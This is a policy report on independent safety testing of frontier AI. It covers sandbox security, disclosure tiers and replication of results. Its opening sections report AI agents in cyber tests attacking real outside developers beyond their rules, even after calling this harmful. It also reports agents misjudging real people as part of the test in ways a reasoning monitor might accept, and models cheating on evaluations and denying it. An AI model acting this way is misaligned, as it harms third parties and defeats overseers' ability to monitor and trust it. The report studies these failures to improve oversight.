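UK AISI gave several causes for the agents' attacks on outsiders. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it appear impossible within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents with correct instructions also attacked outsiders. The institute also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited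 that decision quickly enough as models improved.

UK AISI had reported on its blog in April that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. On July 21, four days before the first unsanctioned action, the institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Both findings showed that agents were exploring well beyond their instructions, which was a good reason to look again at the open internet connection. Still, neither finding suggested that agents would attack strangers, and the agents in the July incident never tried to break out of their sandbox.

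*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published by UK AISI researchers in October, examined the most serious run. The researchers restarted the model from just before it submitted the malicious code and let it continue, with another program simulating the internet so that its actions could have no real effects. They changed the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

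With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But it still attacked in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A clear instruction therefore helps a great deal, and a custodian should always give one, but it cannot be the only barrier. The researchers note that such instructions would normally appear in the prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably.

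Six of the seven models in the study frequently attacked after stating that doing so would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often for the results to mean much. For a custodian, good behaviour in a rehearsal is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in a live test.

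An agent is also harder to monitor when it believes that the people it deals with are part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned this way about the maintainer, on poor evidence, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept this kind of excuse. After a separate incident, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason. A custodian needs controls that work whatever the agent believes, such as a network that refuses every connection except those on an approved list.

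#### Similar failures elsewhere

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the same outside partner built all four tests. An industry-wide custodian would play that role for every developer, so one mistake in its setup could affect them all.

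Finding such cases afterwards is slow and unreliable. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a batch of transcripts and only discovered the fourth incident, from January, in August, while collecting material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI had searched about 40,000 of its own old transcripts by early August.

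### The pause and the restart

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them:

- Agents would get internet access only when staff could justify it, and with finer controls on what they could reach.
- Staff would monitor tests as they ran, with the ability to flag or block actions outside the rules.
- Test designers would assume that a capable model might go beyond its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task was solvable by the intended route.

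On October 1, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that all three changes were in place and that the institute could resume most of its evaluation activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped. In August, the institute had published its conditions for restarting, which made it harder to restart early without anyone noticing. A custodian should also publish its conditions, and preferably have someone outside the organisation confirm that it has met them.

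The institute described this work as a first phase, and some tests remain on hold. It has given METR the transcripts for independent review. A small number of researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw copies with sensitive details removed. A custodian could restrict access to every transcript this way to reduce the risk of insider leaks.

In November, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) similarly advised testers to give agents short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, to rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. The rehearsal seems especially worthwhile, since UK AISI's hour could easily have been a day if staff had needed to find out who was allowed to stop the tests.

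#### When everyone depends on one tester

The pause lasted about nine weeks from the day UK AISI stopped the tests. During it, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber ability. The institute continued some of its work, and on September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But its most realistic cyber tests were unavailable when they would have been most useful.

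For most of those weeks, developers could still turn to CAISI and private testers. If a single custodian held the only copy of the tests, a developer with a finished model would have to wait for an unknown period or release the model untested. Companies losing money each week would press the custodian to restart, and governments worried about foreign competitors might join them. The custodian would then have to rush the repair or let the queue grow.

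Access can also stop for reasons outside the custodian's control. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in late September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access returned only after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. The White House request was still in force when UK AISI announced its restart, so for about ten days the institute was ready to test but could not count on getting new American models.

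A custodian can prepare for an interruption without setting up a second full organisation. Separating the sites for biology and cyber tests would let one continue while the other is closed. The custodian could also keep a set of lower-risk tests, such as simulations with no internet connection, to run during a pause. For the dangerous tests, it could train a reserve team at another institution and keep an encrypted copy of the test items there. A second custodian would give more protection against interruptions and provide a check on results, but it would need its own guards, experts and computers.

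### Staff, money and computing

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. FAS estimated that the larger CAISI it proposed would need 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year, after $155 million to $275 million in setup costs. FAS was arguing for more funding, so its estimates may be high, but the lower annual figure is close to what Britain already spends on UK AISI.

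Money does not fully solve the staffing problem. UK AISI has recruited well despite paying less than private companies, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with new duties, such as awarding research grants. A government would be tempted to give a custodian such duties because it would have the experts. Staff also need some reassurance that their work will continue after a change of director, as has happened at CAISI.

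Test writers are also under pressure to keep up with the models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built in December 2026, so the range is already close to saturated. A custodian that spends all its time running tests, and none building new ones, will soon run out of useful tests.

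Computing costs depend mainly on how long the custodian lets each agent work. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits changed models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. If a custodian gave each model 50 cyber tasks with ten attempts at each, and each attempt cost $200, testing would cost $100,000 per model. If a proper test needed ten times as much work per attempt, it would cost $1 million per model, and testing ten models would use up CAISI's budget.

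Developers could waive the charge, but that could let them decide how much testing to allow, so the agreement should fix the amount of testing beforehand. The custodian can save some money with tools such as UK AISI's optstop, which stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough.

Secure computers are a separate expense. Testing takes far less computing than training, and FAS cites an estimate that a national testing cluster would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 16,000 to train Meta's Llama 3.1. The hard part is protecting the chips from foreign governments, and FAS recommends starting early because secure facilities take a long time to build.

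### How many models a team could test

This rough estimate of whether one custodian could keep up assumes it has 60 technical staff. Half write items, maintain the software and run security, and the other 30 test models in groups of six. Each full test takes four weeks with the model, matching the 20 business days in the EU code, plus two weeks to prepare and write the report, for a total of 36 person-weeks. If each tester works 44 weeks a year and loses a quarter of that time to crashes, repeated runs and late model changes, the team has 990 person-weeks a year, enough for about 27 full tests.

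30 testers × 44 weeks × 0.75 = 990 person-weeks

990 ÷ 36 = 27.5, or about 27 full tests a year

| Change in assumptions | Full tests a year |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| All testing stops for nine weeks | 21 |
| Ten of the 30 testers leave | 18 |
| Eight weeks with each model instead of four | 16 |

UK AISI's record suggests that the estimate is about right. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, to November 2024, and had more than 30 technical researchers that May. At about one model a year for every two researchers, 60 people would evaluate about 30. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models in total, at least 15 of them in the previous 13 months. This is only a rough check because the team was growing and did other research, and the tests have since become longer. The July comparison of two cyber ranges alone took 122 runs. CAISI's total of more than 40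 evaluations by May 2026 is harder to use because one model can go through several evaluations.

If the eight developers in Ho and Berg's review each released four models a year, the custodian would receive 32 models and could fully test 27, leaving five untested every year. If all eight developers delivered a model in the same week, the team's five groups could start on only five, and the other three models would wait six weeks.

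Giving every model the same full test is therefore a poor use of a small team's time. If half the 32 releases were minor updates that needed only 12 person-weeks each, the year's work would fall to 768 person-weeks. The team could then test every release with about a fifth of its time to spare, just enough to absorb a nine-week pause. The custodian would have to run a small sample of items on every new version to decide for itself which updates were minor, because a developer in a hurry has a reason to describe a large change as a small one.

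## Deciding who sees which results

After a hazard test, the custodian has a score, a large set of the model's answers and sometimes a list of ways to get around the model's safeguards. Publishing all of this would give attackers a guide to the model, but without any published results the public would have to trust the custodian's word in place of the developer's. Most proposals therefore use tiered access, which gives each audience a different amount of detail.

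| What the custodian could reveal | What readers gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| That it tested the model | They can see whether every developer gets the same treatment | The news may give away an unreleased product |
| The score | They can compare models | A very high score tells attackers which model to try |
| The method | They can judge how hard the testers tried | A full account of the elicitation is a recipe for getting dangerous answers |
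| Sample items | They can see what the test measures | The items enter training data and may hint at a dangerous idea |
| Specific weaknesses | Developers can repair them | Attackers may use them first |

Once a model is on sale, the custodian can announce that it tested it at almost no risk. The other four decisions are harder.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The most detailed scheme for biology is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025. It sorts the information from a test into 18 categories and three tiers. Anyone may see Tier 1. Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other developers. Tier 3 is for the few parties responsible for dealing with the risk.

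| Tier | Category | What the Forum recommends | Can the tier change with the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | State it without sensitive details | No |
| 1 | Scientific domain | Name the field and perhaps the branch, such as virology | No |
| 1 | General method | Name the type of test and give one example question, with hazardous details removed | No |
| 1 | Method for public benchmarks | Report it in full | No |
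| 1 | Participants | Describe their biological expertise and experience with the model | No |
| 1 | Models tested | Name them, unless this points attackers to a poorly protected model | Yes |
| 1 | Task examples | Show harmless ones | Yes |
| 1 | Analysis | Explain how the evaluators calculated the results | Yes |
| 1 | Main findings | Give scores, human scores and the level of risk | Yes |
| 1 | Public benchmark results | Report them in full | No |
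| 1 | Limitations | Admit small samples, biases and doubts about wider relevance | No |
| 2 | Full threat models | Describe the feared attack in detail, but keep the gravest mostly private | Yes |
| 2 | Detailed methods | Share new techniques and the design of private tests | No |
| 2 | Detailed interpretation | Explain what the scores imply about real harm | Yes |
| 2 | Model enhancements | Describe the elicitation | Yes |
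| 3 | Specific vulnerabilities | Tell those who can act, and others after a repair or a set time, such as 12 months | Yes |
| 3 | Training data | Withhold data that improved the model's biology scores | No |
| 3 | Private datasets | Share only with developers, evaluators and security agencies that need them | No |

The tier can change with the result in eight of the 18 categories. Footnotes to two others let evaluators withhold the branch of biology or describe participants loosely after a worrying result.

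This flexibility makes sense for a single report but leaks information over many. If a custodian names the model in nine reports and refers only to "a recent model" in the tenth, readers will guess that the unnamed model did badly and may identify it from release dates. The custodian can avoid this by fixing the public wording before each test and using the same headings for every model.

#### The dispute over elicitation

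Experts the Forum consulted disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation techniques. Many wanted them public so that readers could interpret low scores. Others worried that the techniques would help people misuse the model. Because there was no consensus, the Forum put the techniques in Tier 2, but suggested that evaluators could publish the hours they spent and general principles such as the use of tools.

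Reporting the hours spent on a test but not the techniques used is a reasonable compromise for safety, since an attacker learns nothing useful from "80 hours". But it doesn't show readers how good the testing was, and 80 hours of poor work can reveal less of what a model can do than ten hours of good work. Someone independent still has to judge whether the techniques were good.

#### Claims that a model cannot do something

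The Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the results describe the model's failure and are probably safer to publish. Outsiders also have more reason to check the claim, since the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the ability. When a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

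The argument is good for methods and scores but doesn't extend to the answer key. The correct answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen is just as hazardous when a model gets the question wrong.

#### Who wrote the tiers

The Forum is the developers' industry body, and the brief describes the tiers as preliminary thinking across its member firms. The brief proposes keeping training data private partly because of "proprietary concerns". A company may fairly protect its trade secrets, but readers should be able to tell which omissions protect the public. A custodian could label each omission with the reason for it, such as hazard, contamination risk or commercial secrecy.

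### The STREAM standard

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, starts from what a reader needs in order to judge a chemical or biological benchmark. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, though normally no more than 23 apply to one test, because some are alternatives for different kinds of marking or comparison. They fall into six groups:

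- Threat relevance: the danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example item with an answer.
- Construction and marking: the number and type of items, the origin of the marking scheme, and how far the markers agreed.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques the testers used.
- Model performance: typical or best scores, the margin of error and the number of runs.
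- Baseline: the scores of human experts, or another point of comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, the time reviewers had before release, and any notable disagreements.

For the yoghurt test, a report that said only "the model scored 54%" would meet almost none of these. A better report would add that the test has 100 items, that two dairy scientists marked the answers and agreed on 92 of them, that experienced cooks scored 48%, and that the company had set its warning line at 60% before testing started.

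STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test.

McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party. A custodian would be well placed to receive the details and write the statement for tests that developers run themselves. The statement has to be specific to be useful to a reader. It should say, for example, "We reviewed the elicitation and found that the testers used the best methods we know of" rather than just "We reviewed the evaluation."

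#### What three reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but no single test met more than 11. The best-reported test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

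None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what results would have overturned its conclusions. The lack of example questions is striking because all three companies are founding members of the Forum, which had recommended just before the reports came out that developers publish one.

The missing details could change a reader's conclusions. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct choice per question, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so the new model looked no more capable. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The Gemini report gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three, although the human score on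 one test came from a harder version of that test.

The three researchers helped write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison is better evidence of reporting habits in 2025 than of compliance. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies for comment, and thought reports were becoming more detailed. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 found a similar gap in 2026.

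### When CAISI stopped publishing

A good reporting standard is no use if someone can forbid the reports. In December 2024, CAISI, then under an earlier name, and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. CAISI's later public reports focused mostly on Chinese models. NIST announced an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and one of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking followed. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers the May 2026 report, the last before the halt. The public had seen reports on only a few of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations.

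On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented a June 2 executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The order set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models, and some officials thought it gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. The pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

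Security is a fair reason to withhold a model's specific weaknesses but a poor reason to withhold its scores, because developers publish their own, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. If the government stops publishing its reports, attackers will still have much the same information, and the public will have only the developer's account.

#### The objections

On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the security agencies' role but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes the full letter.

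Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI had also dropped its results on propaganda and censorship from reports on Chinese models, although it was supposed to study both subjects under the administration's own AI plan. CAISI's 2025 announcement on DeepSeek discussed censorship, but its July 2026 report on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, has no section on it.

Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, made a broader case for openness. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) called for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". It contrasted the weak checks on AI systems with the mathematical proofs an OpenAI system produced, which anyone can verify. The comparison is limited because publishing a hazard test, unlike publishing a proof, can spoil it. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told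 the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy in the public interest.

#### A partial return

The same story, from November 8, went too far in saying that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list includes assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, published since the halt. The first came out on July 17, about five weeks after the *Journal*'s story. The center has also published guidance, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The list has no new assessment devoted to an American developer's model. The administration has kept other parts of its testing secret, including a voluntary framework that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing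 AI models remains hidden* (2026).

American models do appear in the new reports as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model, but its readers can also learn how well two American models attack software. On the cyber test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7%.

The report is otherwise a good example of what a custodian could tell the public. It gives margins of error and explains that CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for the ability tests but left their built-in refusals in place. It also says that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks. Keeping that result secret would protect very little, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and strip out its safeguards.

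*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, and Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights by July 27. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A warning at that point still gives companies a few days to prepare.

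The Kimi report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, not 21.4%. A change in test settings could easily explain the difference, but readers can check this only if testers publish their settings each time.

A custodian should have a written right to publish its public summaries on a default date, such as the day of the model's release. An official who wanted to block a summary would have to object in writing, and the custodian would announce the objection even if it could not give the reason. Officials could still interfere for political reasons, but the public would know that they had objected.

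### Tear lines

Intelligence agencies often need to share a finding without exposing how they got it. One method is a tear line, which separates the secret part of a document from a version of the main finding that omits the sources and methods. On paper, staff could tear the page at the line and hand over the part that was safe to share. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) asked the administration to use a similar format to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with an unclassified explanation and, if necessary, a classified annex.

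A tear line would have let officials argue over individual sentences of CAISI's reports while the rest was published. The GLM-5.2 assessment is already written in much this way. It describes the center's private test of cyber safeguards as 30 requests covering activities such as sabotage and evading defences, but shows none of them. For the biology test, it gives neither the number of requests nor their topics. It discloses only that the test measures whether a model complies and in how much detail, not whether its answers are correct.

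The text above the line has to give an accurate picture to someone who reads only that part. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous question that testers ask directly but answers a third of them after some persuasion. "The model refused every dangerous question we asked directly" would be true but would mislead almost everyone. If the custodian can't yet disclose that persuasion worked, it should leave out the refusals too.

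### One result in four versions

Suppose an invented company, Hillcrest, submits a model called Alder 2. The custodian finds that it is better than most virologists at solving laboratory problems, and that its safeguards have a hole. The public receives this on the day of release:

> We tested Alder 2, made by Hillcrest, on 150 private questions about problems in virology laboratories. With its refusals and filters off, it answered 54% correctly, while virologists averaged 40%. Two specialists spent five working days trying to raise the model's score. The model could probably help people who already have laboratory training, but we cannot tell from this test whether it could guide a beginner. We publish our findings on every model's safeguards six months after release.

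The last sentence appears in every public summary, so its presence is not a sign of a problem with this one. The custodian also prints an example question from its harmless set.

Vetted researchers get a second page:

> Of the 150 questions, 40 cover restricted subjects. Alder 2 answered 18 of these correctly (45%) and 63 of the other 110 (57%), with one attempt at each. It could search the web and run code, and we had trained it further on 300 practice questions. Two experts marked every answer without knowing which model wrote it, and agreed on 93% of them. Please do not share this page outside your team.

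Unlike the public, they can now work out that the 12-point gap between the two groups of questions could easily be due to chance. They can also object that 300 practice questions were too few, but they still don't know which restricted subjects the test covers.

Other developers receive a warning:

> We have found a way to get restricted biological information from a model with its safeguards on. Your models may have the same weakness. If you send us a current version by May 14, we will check it.

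The Forum's Tier 2 allows this kind of warning if it reveals neither the model nor the method. Competitors don't need the method here, because the custodian can run the check itself. They may still guess the model if Hillcrest is the only company with a recent release, so the custodian should send these warnings quarterly, each covering all the models it tested that quarter.

Hillcrest gets the details it needs for a repair:

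> With its safeguards on, Alder 2 refused all 40 restricted questions when we put each one in a single message. When we split each question across several messages, it answered 12 correctly. Your filter appears to check each message separately. We attach five new examples of the fault, none from the test. Please send us a corrected version by May 14.

The examples are new so that Hillcrest cannot simply train the model to refuse the test questions. A government agency that can delay the release might also receive this version.

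Before the custodian sends anything, someone who did not write the four texts should read them side by side, as a rival or a journalist might after a leak. That reader would notice that Hillcrest and its competitors have the same deadline, May 14, which is enough to connect the anonymous warning to Alder 2. The custodian should change one of the dates.

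## Checking the custodian's results independently

A single body wrote the test questions, ran them and marked the answers, so readers of all four versions of the Alder 2 result rely on it. An outsider checking the 54% could be asking any of three questions.

- Was the run honest? The custodian should have used the items, model and marking rules it reported, and the model should have solved the items by fair means.
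- Would another team get the same score?
- Do the items measure the danger they are meant to measure?

Suppose a testing body reports that a model scored 54% on the yoghurt test. The run was dishonest if the body dropped ten hard items after seeing the answers. Another team might get 41% because it allowed one attempt per item instead of five. Even an honest and repeatable score might poorly predict whether a cook using the model would succeed in making yoghurt.

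| Check | Was the run honest? | Would another team get the same score? | Do the items measure the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted reviewers read the items | Only if they also read the transcripts | No | Partly; they can spot wrong keys and unrealistic tasks |
| A second custodian runs the same items | Yes, if it gets its own access to the model | Yes | No; it repeats any fault in the items |
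| A second custodian runs its own items | Partly | Only roughly | Partly, if the two sets agree |
| The custodian publishes a sample | No | For the sample only | Partly |
| The custodian publishes retired items | Late | Late | Late, and only for harmless items |
| The custodian publishes a fingerprint of the items | Yes, for changes to the items | No | No |

None of these checks fully answers the last question, because they examine the test and not the people who might misuse a model. Answering it takes trials such as the one in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without AI. Reviewers can at least ask what a test was designed to do. Ho and Berg note that one widely used set of biology questions was designed to help developers train hazardous knowledge out of models, not to measure practical laboratory knowledge.

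### Reading the items

The custodian can let cleared outside specialists read a random sample of items and answer keys. Suppose 20 of a test's 400 keys are wrong and the reviewers check 50. The first key they pick has a 380/400 chance of being correct. If it is, the second has a 379/399 chance, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives about a 6% chance that every key in the sample is correct, so the reviewers have about a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong key.

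| Keys checked, out of 400 | Chance of finding a fault if 20 are wrong | Chance if 4 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 73% | 23% |
| 50 | 94% | 42% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 69% |

The reviewers would typically find two or three of the 20 wrong keys, so finding even one is a reason to check the whole set. Missing four wrong keys matters less, since they could change a model's score by at most one percentage point. Faults in the test software, such as OpenAI's "single_true" label, can affect far more items, so reviewers should inspect the software too.

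The calculation holds only if the reviewers choose the sample. A custodian that picked the 50 itself could pick its best.

Sampling is harder with restricted items. The invented set had 140 of these, and about seven would have faults. Reading 50 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one fault but shows outsiders more than a third of the most dangerous material. Reading 20 lowers the chance to 67%. The custodian could divide the 50 among five reviewers in a supervised room, so that nobody reads more than ten.

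Reviewers should also read transcripts of the model's attempts, because a model can cheat without anyone at the custodian intending it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models that cheated in UK AISI's cyber tests would not admit it when asked. An automated grader that checks only the final answer would count a successful cheat as a solved task.

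Transcripts can also reveal bad tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by an international network of government AI institutes. One test used Intercode, a set of 79 hacking and coding tasks. The institutes had a language model scan the transcripts for problems that were not the agent's fault. In about half the runs, the agent had tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. The scan also flagged failed attempts to reach the internet in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may have been hard only because the test machines lacked something the task needed. A second team using the same machines would have got the same low scores and would have needed the transcripts to see why.

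### Running the same items again

A second team can repeat a test to find out how much of the score came from the first team's choices. The network tried this in October and November 2024, when the US, UK and Singapore institutes each ran the same public tests on Meta's openly available model Llama 3.1 405B. They met weekly and recorded their settings and prompts.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
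| GSM8K, school mathematics | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0, reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

A technical fault caused a 6.5-point gap between Singapore's and the US's results on GSM8K, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The teams shared their code and logs and found that they had read the model's answers differently and set different length limits. After they corrected these differences, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

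The reading scores differed because the US team had spent extra time on its prompts and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake. The UK and US scores were 9.4 points apart, although each had a margin of error of less than half a point, because such margins account only for chance and not for differences between testers' methods.

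The later exercise that Seah and colleagues describe was better controlled. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran two open models under agreed baseline settings, with ten attempts at each task, and then changed one setting at a time. The choice of test affected scores most. Rewording the prompts or removing a tool made no significant difference overall, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output.

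The findings suggest that teams can get closely matching results when they use the same setup. But the two models were probably too weak to show how much settings matter on the hardest tasks, since they averaged only around 10% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges.

Even under one setup, results depended heavily on chance. On 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and the other model did the same on 45. A second team that gave each model one attempt per task could get a noticeably different score even if neither team made a mistake. Uncertainty about the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough for similar tests.

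Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) agreed on the main features of their agent before jointly testing it on 12 routine office tasks. A custodian and its checker could likewise agree on an agent's main features and test it together on harmless items, fixing faults like Singapore's before anyone handles a restricted item.

### Running different items

A second custodian that writes its own test items will not repeat errors in the first one's answer key, but its score will differ by chance even if its items are equally hard. Suppose each custodian uses 200 items and the model's true score is 50%. The typical chance error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 points, in each score and √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points, in the difference between them. Chance commonly produces differences up to about twice that size, so a 10-point gap is no evidence that either custodian did anything wrong. Each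 would need about 770 items to reduce that 10-point range to 5 points.

More attempts per item help much more when both bodies use the same items. The next table is for a hypothetical model that always solves a quarter of the items, never solves another quarter, and has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of the rest. This pattern is roughly in line with the Intercode results.

| 200 items each | One attempt per item | Ten attempts per item |
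|---|---|---|
| Different items | Gaps of up to 10 points are common | 7 points |
| Same items | 7 points | 2 points |

If the two bodies use different items, one may by chance have drawn more items the model can solve, and rerunning the same items doesn't correct for that.

#### Joint tests by the US and UK

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, using different sets of cyber challenges. US AISI, since renamed CAISI, ran the 40 Cybench challenges and allowed ten attempts at each. o1 solved 45% of them at least once, and the best of the older comparison models solved 35%. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. On those it rated suitable for technical people without security training, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model solved 90%. At the next difficulty level, both solved 46%.

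In the American test, o1 was ahead by 18 tasks to 14, too small a lead to settle the ranking. In the British test, it was behind or level. The institutes warned that their results were not a reliable comparison of models. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, and both teams had to adapt their software. The exercise was more useful for improving the teams' methods. Experts from the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the American transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were.

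The institutes had evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same way a few weeks earlier, running tests that NIST called "separate but complementary".

#### Agreement on GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the two institutes published separate cyber results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and this time they largely agreed. CAISI relied mainly on ExploitBench and a set of 285 hacking challenges, and concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also reports that GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, based on five attempts at each of the institute's own 70 narrow tasks. On UK AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. UK AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has few such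 networks.

This is the best example so far of two government testers reaching the same conclusion with different items. The comparison worked because both had also tested older models. A score of 54% on one custodian's items cannot be compared directly with 46% on another's, but "about as good as Opus 4.6" means much the same on both. Two custodians should therefore agree on a few older models that both will test, preferably ones with public weights, which a developer cannot withdraw.

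CAISI also uses item response theory, a technique from school examinations, to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and Opus 4.6 at 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve about 76% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. Two custodians could put their results on one such scale if they had tested enough of the same models.

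### When the tester and the developer disagree

In April 2025, Epoch AI reported that o3 scored about 10% on FrontierMath in its own tests, against the 25% OpenAI had announced in December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* suggests that both the model and the test could have changed in between. A similar gap had appeared with a smaller model, o3-mini, and Epoch AI gave several possible reasons for it in a comment quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, including better supporting software at OpenAI, more computing power and a different set of problems. It also said it lacked "full insight into their methods". These explanations are all plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI could test them.

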